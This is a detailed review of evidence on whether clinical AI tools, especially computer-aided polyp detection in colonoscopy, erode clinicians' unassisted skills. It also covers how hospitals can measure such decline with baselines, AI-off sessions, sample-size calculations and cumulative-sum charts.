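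A clinician can also improve at some tasks while losing skill at others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, give the example of a doctor who does paperwork better with AI but becomes dependent on it for difficult diagnoses. They call a shift from memorising facts to checking AI output "restructuring", and count it separately from loss.

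A change described as restructuring can still be harmful. *AI In Dental Education* defines the new skill of appraising AI as judging an output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own independent reasoning. A dentist who cannot interpret an X-ray has little independent reasoning to judge the AI's output against, so the new skill depends partly on the old one. A change is deliberate only if somebody has decided which skill staff can give up and who will do the work if the software fails.

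### Lost ability or reduced effort

A clinician who misses a lesion may have lost the ability to recognise it, or may still have that ability but have looked less carefully. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but the two causes need different remedies.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a fairly clear case of lost ability. Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks and could not have recovered the knowledge by trying harder.

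In the Polish colonoscopy study, after clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. The explanations are mostly about effort and habit. The researchers suggest that regular use makes clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the study, suggests that doctors may lose the stamina for careful searching (Rosenbluth, in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*). Grover, in a post on endoscopy training, writes that doctors may search differently because they expect the software to mark anything suspicious.

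Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. They expect the basic abilities to be more resilient, because training people on one mental task rarely improves their performance on others. On this view, an endoscopist might lose the habit of searching carefully but keep the underlying capacity for attention. This evidence is indirect, because an ability that is hard to improve through training could still decline through disuse.

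A hospital can separate ability from effort by testing clinicians when they are trying their best. Suppose radiologists find 85% of pneumothoraces in daily work and 90% in an unhurried test before a tool arrives. A year later, they find only 75% in daily work when the tool is off. If they still score 90% on a new test of similar difficulty, they have kept the ability but are using it less carefully. If their test score has also dropped to 80%, they have lost some of the ability. If they score normally on the first 20 images but poorly on the last 20, that would suggest a loss of stamina, provided their scores did not drop this way in the earlier test.

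Radiologists who have lost skills need teaching and practice. Those who have kept their skills would learn nothing new from a refresher course, but they may need a shorter list on days without the tool, a second reader, or a clear notice that the tool is off.

### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about deskilling has four steps:

1. Clinicians who work with AI get less practice at a skill.
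2. Skills decline without practice.
3. Clinicians still need the skill when the tool is absent, wrong or in need of supervision.
4. Patients are therefore at greater risk.

#### Whether AI reduces practice

Much of the work AI takes over does not involve clinical judgement. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* lists documentation, billing and scheduling among the tasks AI can automate, and a doctor who does less billing loses no skill that matters to patients. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39% of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

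This is a good answer to claims about AI in general but a poor one to claims about a tool that searches images. A radiologist with a pneumothorax tool may read as many X-rays as ever, yet get less practice at searching them if the flags show where to look. The same could happen with a language model that writes a complete diagnosis before the doctor has thought about the case. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that doctors would then check explanations instead of generating them. They predict that such doctors would think of fewer diagnoses on their own, miss more planted errors and do temporarily worse when the AI is withdrawn.

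How people use an AI tool affects how much they learn. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students whose AI tool would solve practice problems for them did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Students whose AI acted as a tutor, probing what they knew instead of giving answers, did no worse on the test than those who had practiced without AI. Scientific American describes another experiment, in which software engineers who had used an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who had not. Both experiments tested people learning something new, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about skill loss in experienced doctors.

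#### Whether unpractised skills decline

Cash and colleagues call practice a necessary defence against forgetting, and few psychologists would dispute that as a generalisation. It is unclear whether, and how quickly, doctors lose a skill they have exercised for decades when they stop practising it. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), commenting on the *Lancet* article, expected experienced colonoscopists' skill at detecting polyps to be relatively resilient, and inferred that if AI can erode it, factual knowledge must be at even greater risk. But if the skill is resilient, a sudden drop in performance could equally mean that the doctors still had it and were using it less carefully.

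There is little direct evidence from medicine. Natali and colleagues found 22 papers on AI and deskilling that met their criteria. Six were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The accountants' case shows that people can forget how to do routine work after ten years of automation, but not what happens to a radiologist after one year. Cash and colleagues say it is still an open question how a person's initial level of skill affects the decline and how often refresher training is needed. A hospital therefore has reason to expect some decline but little basis for estimating how fast it will happen.

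#### Whether clinicians still need the skill

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that skills fade and asks, "So what?" In Rosenbluth's article, he argues that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, the way doctors did in the 1700s, and that patients are no worse off. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, he says that forgetting how to read a map is also fine.

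Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, gives a harder example in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* He used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to fix complications inside the patient because they did not know how to open an abdomen. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without doing so.

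This is one surgeon's recollection, and it refers to "many" complications, not all. Even if it is right, patients who had complications during those years still needed somebody who could operate the old way. The example shows that a skill can become less necessary over time, but not that a hospital can let the skill lapse before that happens.

Ahmad replies to Wachter that AI needs lasting human supervision because its performance can change as conditions do. Even a change in the overhead lighting can make its results badly wrong. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" Ahmad asks. Unlike a stethoscope, which leaves the doctor to interpret the sound, a detection tool supplies an interpretation, and somebody has to know when it is wrong.

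The experiments on automation bias weaken Ahmad's point without refuting it. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often made mistakes when the AI was wrong, so keeping the skill does not guarantee good supervision. But a radiologist without the skill would be even less likely to notice an error.

AI tools can also be unavailable. Wachter points out that a doctor used to AI may move to an employer that doesn't have it. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* raises the same problem for fertility clinics, because not all of them have the time-lapse imaging that the software needs. An embryologist who relies on the software may have to assess embryos by eye in the next job.

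The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that not everybody needs to keep every reserve skill, as long as someone in the system has it (Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*). The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because an enemy might jam GPS. Most sailors will never need this skill, but a few who have it may be enough to guide a fleet.

Whether this works in a hospital depends on how soon the patient needs the skill. If a network outage takes down the pneumothorax tool at 2 a.m., an expert who comes in at 9 is too late to help a patient whose lung has collapsed. The outage also affects every X-ray in the department, so one skilled reader may not be able to keep up. For embryo assessment or a planned operation, there may be time to call in a colleague or send the patient elsewhere. A few experts could also carry out the periodic audits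 that supervision requires, but whoever is treating the patient has to catch errors in that patient's case.

#### Whether patients are worse off

Even if clinicians lose a skill they still need, patients may gain more from the tool than they lose. Suppose 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and radiologists without AI would find 800 of them. A hospital buys a tool that correctly flags 800 of the 1,000. The radiologists accept all the correct flags and find some of the cases the tool misses, so more than 800 patients are now diagnosed.

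| | Radiologists find 60% of the tool's misses | Radiologists find 30% of the tool's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works normally and flags 800 | 920 found | 860 found |
| Faulty update, tool flags 500 | 800 found | 650 found |

The optimists are right that radiologists who have lost some skill (the right-hand column) still find more cases while the tool works than radiologists did before the hospital had AI. They find 860, which is 60 more. But they also miss 60 patients they would have found if they had kept their skill. After a faulty update, that gap grows to 150, and they find fewer cases than radiologists did before AI.

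To decide whether a skill is worth preserving, a hospital should compare clinicians who use the tool and still have the skill with clinicians who use the tool but have lost it. Comparing care with and without AI helps decide whether to use the tool at all. Wachter wants doctors to keep their skills but rejects deskilling as a reason to avoid AI, because current care is already poor for many patients.

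### A trainee who has never worked without AI

During an AI outage, an experienced radiologist goes back to an old way of working, but a trainee who has always used AI may be reading an X-ray alone for the first time. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this kind of training to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. The post also warns that trainees whose own reasoning is weak make poor supervisors of AI, because they may not notice a flawed assumption or missing context.

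These trainees may never have to do some tasks without AI, as proved true for many of Chehade's complications, but nobody can know that when the training begins. A department may also be falsely reassured by how well it has handled outages, because most senior staff still have skills they learned before AI arrived and can take over when it fails. As they retire, the staff handling an outage will have fewer skills of their own to fall back on.

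AI can also help trainees learn. Appiah cites a trial in a Harvard physics course in which students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active class with a skilled instructor. The tutor broke problems into steps and gave hints instead of answers. The students also knew they would have to take in-class exams without it, which gave them a reason to learn the material.

### When the disease categories change

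The skills discussed so far involve recognising conditions whose definitions stay the same. A pneumothorax, for example, is the same condition whether or not software finds it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes a different problem, in which clinicians keep their skills but the definitions of the diseases they learned to recognise change. Precision medicine causes this by grouping patients by molecular features, risk or likely response to treatment, and AI contributes by generating new risk scores and subgroups.

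For example, after treatment for a blood cancer, a patient may be in remission by the usual criteria while a sensitive molecular test still detects traces of it. A haematologist who learned to tell remission from relapse now has to treat a state that is neither and explain it to the patient. A doctor who recognises lupus at once may find that researchers have divided it into overlapping immune processes with different outlooks and treatments.

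Doctors have always had to keep up with new classifications, but Germenis argues that this deserves a new name because there is no settled new skill to learn. The grouping that best predicts a patient's outlook may differ from the one that best guides treatment, and further research can change both. Clinicians also still need the old categories. The situation therefore differs from obsolescence, in which nobody needs the old skill, and from deliberate change, in which a known new skill replaces it.

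The argument is conceptual, and Germenis offers no measurements of clinicians. The haematologist's case isn't deskilling on the ordinary definition, because the haematologist has lost no skill. But it does show a limit of skill tests. An examiner who marks answers against the traditional categories could give the haematologist full marks for a diagnosis that no longer determines the treatment. More practice without AI would not help, since the skill is still intact. Germenis instead wants clinicians to learn to use disease categories while recognising that the categories serve several purposes and can change.

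### What surveys of clinicians show

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, as were 68% of patients. The polling company Ipsos questioned only 203 doctors and 152 nurses for the survey in March 2026, so the seven-point difference between the professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer also sells clinical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians view other sources of advice.

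These figures measure worry about deskilling rather than actual loss of skill, because nobody tested the respondents' skills. People may worry about deskilling because they have noticed it in themselves, seen it in a colleague or read about it in the news.

In the American Medical Association's larger survey, doctors were more concerned about others losing skills than about losing their own. Of those who answered, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more likely to be concerned about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%).

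The low figure for their own skills is not reassuring. Wachter told Rosenbluth that a decline may be obvious in data from thousands of procedures, but doubted that individual doctors in the colonoscopy study had noticed any change in themselves. If that is generally true, doctors who are losing skill may be no more worried than those who are not.

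## Measuring unassisted skill: the colonoscopy evidence

Most of the direct evidence on whether AI changes clinicians' unassisted performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Colonoscopy suits this research because an endoscopist can work with the software one day and without it the next, and many clinics already track how often each endoscopist finds polyps.

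### The adenoma detection rate

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It is a respected measure because it predicts patients' later outcomes. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition*, a review of such measures, cites a screening study in which patients whose endoscopist had an ADR below 20% were 10 to 12 times as likely to develop cancer before their next examination. In another study it cites, each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of these cancers.

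The ADR has several weaknesses as a measure of skill. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, so an endoscopist can search less carefully after finding the first without lowering their ADR. The standard version leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can also become cancer and are harder to see. The ADR also depends heavily on the mix of patients. In the Polish study described below, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 55% to 45%, the ADR would drop by about two points even if nobody's skill changed.

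AI may also weaken the link between a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) and a lower risk of cancer. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that a high ADR probably protects patients because it reflects a careful inspection of the whole bowel. Software that marks tiny adenomas already on the screen raises the ADR without making the inspection more thorough, so a clinic could use it to improve its figures.

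### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) started the debate. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the tool.

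| | Before CADe | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The main comparison covers the 1,443 procedures without AI. The ADR fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been working for an average of nearly 28 years.

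The fall seems to have been in the less dangerous adenomas. Endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers before the introduction of AI and eight after it. These numbers are too small to rule out a loss that matters.

The fall also differed between centres. At the centre with the highest starting rate, the ADR dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. In the other three combined, it dropped from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop at the best-performing centres could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by more ordinary ones.

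### Did the software cause the fall?

A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas.

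This objection is weaker than it looks because the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland suspending its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off the waiting list. If diagnostic work replaced screening work, the endoscopists' total workload may have changed much less.

But the suspension also changed the mix of patients, and those from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would remove only part of that difference, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. If endoscopists withdrew the scope faster in the second period, that alone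 could have lowered the ADR.

The ADR of 25.3% on AI-on days is the most puzzling figure. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. With the same patients and the same skill, the Polish endoscopists should have done better with AI than they had before it was introduced. They did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the ADR on both kinds of day. Or perhaps the endoscopists had become less careful on all days and the software made up only part of the loss. The figures fit both explanations. Researchers could have distinguished between them by following similar clinics without AI over the same months.

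The change happened quickly, which makes forgetting a less likely explanation. The average endoscopist performed only about 39 of the AI-assisted colonoscopies in the table, plus some during the settling-in period and in screening. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habit is more likely. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment that suggests how habits might change. Endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when CADe was on, as if they were waiting for the software to point things out. The experiment did not test whether this habit persists when the software is off.

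In another letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel lining and judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the Polish data give it little support. If effort had moved to more valuable work, some other result should have improved, but neither the detection of advanced adenomas nor the share of complete examinations did.

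In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reasonably describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for randomised trials to test whether the effect is real. The study is a good reason for other hospitals to measure unassisted performance, but the six-point fall it found is not an estimate of how much skill clinicians lose by using AI.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

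A larger and longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients who had CADe with similar patients who did not, leaving 2,356 in each group. An earlier conference abstract on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), reported an ADR of 40.5% with CADe and 32.4% without it.

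The researchers looked for changes in skill using cumulative-sum charts, which keep a running score of results against a target. They split the endoscopists into high detectors, whose ADR was at least 25% before CADe arrived, and low detectors. Over the three years, the high detectors' results in procedures without CADe improved, while the low detectors' results showed no significant change.

These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The hospital had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used CADe, so improvement unrelated to AI over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. According to the conference abstract, the low detectors' scores stayed between the lines for acceptable and unacceptable performance, so their performance could not be classified as either. The study had 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). That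 is an average of 44 matched procedures without CADe each, or about 15 a year, which is far too few to track individuals' skill.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the Japanese study, calls the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It also notes that the research team included developers of the CADe system, who had an interest in a favourable result, but does not say that this affected the findings. The Polish study had commercial ties too. Yuichi Mori, who has received consultancy fees from Olympus, the maker of the software in both studies, is an author of both the Polish paper and the Japanese conference abstract, so the two results do not come from opposing research groups.

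The editorial wrongly says that the ADR in the Polish study fell "especially among less experienced endoscopists". The study included no inexperienced endoscopists, and Budzyń and colleagues call for further research on less experienced ones for that reason. A hospital that believed the editorial's claim might monitor only its trainees.

#### The dispute over missed cancers

Henry and East accept that the Japanese endoscopists kept up their ADR, but note that the group without CADe had more of the most serious findings. They suggest that CADe may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps, so they miss lesions that matter more. The Japanese team gives these figures in *Reply to Henry and East*.

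| | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

The published percentages exaggerate the difference. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the 79 high-grade adenomas found without CADe amount to 3.4%, not 4.6%. The published figures make sense only as shares of all the lesions found, which would be about 2,400 with CADe and 1,700 without it. When software finds more small polyps, serious lesions become a smaller share of the total even if nobody misses any. Per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas are almost the same, at 3.1% with CADe and 3.4% without it. The cancer rates still differ, at 0.7% and 1.3%, and that gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

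The Japanese team replies that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so endoscopists would hardly have needed software to see them. The team thinks it more likely that the matching failed to make the two groups of patients equally healthy. This is plausible, but it also weakens the study's main finding. If the patients without CADe had more disease, they would have had more adenomas to find, which could have kept the unassisted ADR up.

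Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether raising the ADR with AI prevents cancer.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Instead of the ADR, the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A clinic can record this share without waiting for the laboratory.

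| | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

CADe helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but one of three or four points is quite possible.

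The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. The group's final phase began long after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that final phase. The measure may also have missed a decline like the one in Poland, because it excludes polyps under 5 mm and the Polish decline was not in advanced adenomas.

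The two studies also address different questions, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once endoscopists stop using the tool. A hospital worried about an outage is closer to the Polish situation, because its staff will have been using the software the day before.

### What the Veterans study does not measure

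*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) is the largest study of CADe in routine practice. It covered about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which randomly chose 42 facilities to receive CADe devices, and another 97 served as controls. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with CADe and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities.

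This is strong evidence that making CADe available helps endoscopists find adenomas. In the Polish paper, Budzyń and colleagues suggested that trials may exaggerate the benefit of CADe, because endoscopists who use it on some patients may do worse than usual on the patients they examine without it. The Veterans' control facilities had no devices to cause such an effect, and the gain relative to them was still about five points.

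The study did not measure unassisted skill, because the researchers knew which facilities had the devices but not which colonoscopies used them. About three-quarters of 124 surveyed endoscopists said they used CADe in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The 54.9% figure is therefore an average across assisted and unassisted colonoscopies.

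Suppose endoscopists used CADe in 80% of procedures. The observed average could then reflect an assisted ADR of 56% and an unassisted ADR that had stayed at 50.7%, or an assisted ADR of 58% and an unassisted ADR that had fallen to 42.5%. A hospital that tracks only its overall ADR cannot tell these cases apart either. An editorial published with the study warns that CADe could become a crutch for trainees, hiding poor skills until they have to work without it (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

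Dominitz and colleagues say the effect of CADe on endoscopists' skills is still unknown. It may now be harder to determine within the organisation, which has used the results to justify buying CADe for all its facilities and will soon have none left as controls.

### Trainees and other specialties

Evidence about people who train with AI is even more limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists who had trained with or without CADe. Those who trained with it scored better on quality measures, but with so few people, the difference may reflect who was in each group rather than how they trained.

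*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that CADe improves adenoma detection by these endoscopists while it is on. The paper lists how well they later perform without CADe as the priority for future research.

Other specialties have almost no comparable evidence. Sánchez searched for studies of whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI and found direct evidence in only one, the Polish study. A radiology department that wants to know how its own tool affects its radiologists' skills will have to measure the effect.

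### How many procedures it takes

A department that wants to detect a fall like the Polish one needs enough unassisted procedures both before and after the tool arrives. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance that a real fall of that size will show up as statistically significant. If *p*₁ is the earlier rate and *p*₂ the later one, the number needed in each period is approximately

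(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 procedures in each period (7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036), and smaller changes require far more.

| ADR falls from 28.4% to | Unassisted procedures needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 18.4% | 280 |
| 22.4% | 820 |
| 25.4% | 3,430 |

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370.

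A single clinician seldom reaches 820 colonoscopies, though a busy department can. The average endoscopist in the Polish study performed 42 unassisted colonoscopies before the tool was introduced and 34 afterward. At those volumes, the margin of error on the change in one person's ADR is about 20 percentage points either way, so a ranking of endoscopists by their change in ADR would mostly reflect chance. Even with 100 procedures in each period, a six-point fall would reach statistical significance only about one time in six.

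### Baselines and AI-off sessions

The most important step is to record how well staff perform before the tool goes live, because the department can't collect a clean baseline once everyone has been exposed to it. Alongside the result of each colonoscopy, the department should record the patient's age and sex, the reason for the examination, the quality of the bowel preparation and the withdrawal time. If the adenoma detection rate later falls, these records can help show whether the patients changed or the endoscopists began to hurry.

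After launch, the department needs AI-off sessions, in which staff do routine work with the software disabled. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend these sessions for practice, along with auditing performance with and without AI as two separate indicators. The sessions can measure unassisted skill only if their patients are comparable with those treated with the software on. If endoscopists can choose when to switch the software off, they may do so for patients who look straightforward. The Polish centres avoided this by setting the software to switch on and off automatically by date.

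The time of day also affects comparisons of ADR with and without CADe. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found an ADR of 49.9% with CADe in an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without CADe, it was about 40% throughout. The software would therefore appear to add nine points if a department compared mornings with CADe to afternoons without it, but nothing if it compared only afternoons.

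The main difficulty in measuring unassisted skill is the time it takes. The Veterans' hospitals perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year in 155 units, or roughly 1,550 each. A unit of that size that switched CADe off one day in ten would perform about 155 unassisted procedures a year and would take more than five years to reach the 820 needed. With a longer baseline of 3,000 earlier unassisted procedures, it would need only about 445 procedures with CADe off to detect the same fall, which would take just under three years. However, a baseline that goes back two years includes older equipment and different staff.

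Knowing that the software is off may also make endoscopists more careful than they would be in an unexpected outage, especially if they think somebody is judging them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes periodic AI-off checks as an outside measure of skill, but recommends keeping records meant for clinicians' development separate from any evaluation of them. Because the figures reveal little about individuals, a department would lose almost nothing by reporting them only for the whole group.

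### Cumulative-sum charts

A single comparison can take years to reveal a drop in performance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal it sooner because it updates a score after every procedure and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the usual formula. The department first chooses two failure rates, one it considers normal and one it considers unacceptable. In colonoscopy, a "failure" is an examination that finds no adenoma, though most of these patients have none.

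Using the Polish figures as an example, normal performance is an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4% (a failure rate of 71.6%), and unacceptable performance is an ADR of 22.4% (a failure rate of 77.6%).

1. The score starts at zero.
2. After an examination with no adenoma, add log(0.776 ÷ 0.716), or 0.08.
3. After an examination with an adenoma, add log(0.224 ÷ 0.284), which is −0.24.
4. If the score would drop below zero, set it to zero.
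5. If the score reaches a limit chosen in advance, investigate.

The logarithms are natural. Finding an adenoma moves the score about three times as far as a clear examination does, because it is less common. Ten colonoscopies might go like this, with the scores rounded.

| Colonoscopy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma found? | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
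| Score | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

After the third colonoscopy the score would be −0.08, so it resets to zero. Without this reset, a long run of good results would push the score far below zero and delay the alarm when performance later drops.

A lower limit detects a real change sooner but produces more false alarms, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains for surgical results. By a standard approximation, a chart with a limit of 3 takes about 240 procedures on average to detect a fall to 22.4%, and produces a false alarm about every 2,000 procedures if nothing has changed. Lowering the limit to 2 cuts the average delay to about 135 procedures but produces a false alarm about every 550.

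The chart's delay of 240 procedures is much shorter than the 820 in the power calculation, but it achieves this by assuming that the department knows its normal ADR exactly and by tolerating more false alarms. With the limit at 3, about 30% of departments whose performance had not changed would get at least one alarm within 820 procedures. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at recent cases, but it doesn't prove that anybody has lost skill.

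The basic chart also treats every patient alike, so a month of younger patients could trigger a false alarm. A risk-adjusted version adjusts each step for the patient's chance of having an adenoma found, so an examination that finds none adds more to the score for a 70-year-old man than for a 40-year-old woman.

Even a chart is slow when it tracks a single endoscopist. For one who performs 200 colonoscopies a year, 20 of them with AI off, the chart would take an average of 12 years to trigger an alarm.

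### Whether switching off the tool is fair to patients

AI-off sessions raise the same ethical question as hiding a tool's output at random, because patients may get worse care, without having agreed to it, so that the hospital can check its staff. The Veterans figures suggest that for every 100 patients examined without CADe, about five would leave with adenomas that an endoscopist with CADe would have found.

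How much they lose depends on whether the extra adenomas matter. In the pooled trials that Zhou cites, CADe slightly increased detection of advanced growths, from 11.5% to 12.7%. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial at centres that already had a high ADR, most of the extra adenomas were tiny and detection of advanced ones was comparable. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, CADe also leads endoscopists to remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, and no randomised trial has shown that it reduces bowel cancer or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association decided in 2025 to make no recommendation for or against it.

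There is one hint of a larger benefit. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports fewer cancers between examinations in American records from 2022 to 2025 than in records from 2015 to 2019. But the researchers compared two periods, not patients with and without AI, so other improvements over that time could explain the difference.

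On this evidence, a limited number of AI-off colonoscopies is defensible. The Polish ethics committee took a similar view when it waived individual consent for the trial, partly because the device was already approved for routine use. The case for them will weaken if a trial shows that CADe prevents cancer. A hospital can also keep the software on for the patients who benefit most from it. In the 2026 trial, the gain was greatest, at 7.9 points, among patients who had tested positive for hidden blood in their stool. A hospital that exempts these patients also has to leave them out of the baseline.

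Another option is to hide the software's output from the endoscopist but show it to a colleague, who points out any marked polyp the endoscopist misses. A trial mentioned in the editorial on the Japanese study had a second observer monitor CADe in this way. The patient keeps most of the software's benefit, and the hospital learns what the endoscopist would have missed. However, this method requires a second person in the room, and endoscopists who know they are being watched may search differently.

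### Simulation

Endoscopists can also be tested on recorded cases, so no patient has to go without AI assistance. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, suggest simulation as a way to protect critical skills, and the same material can measure them. Endoscopists could watch 100 short clips of expert-confirmed polyps from old colonoscopies, mixed with clips that show no polyp, and press a button when they see a polyp. They would repeat the test a year later with new clips of both kinds, similar in difficulty to the first set.

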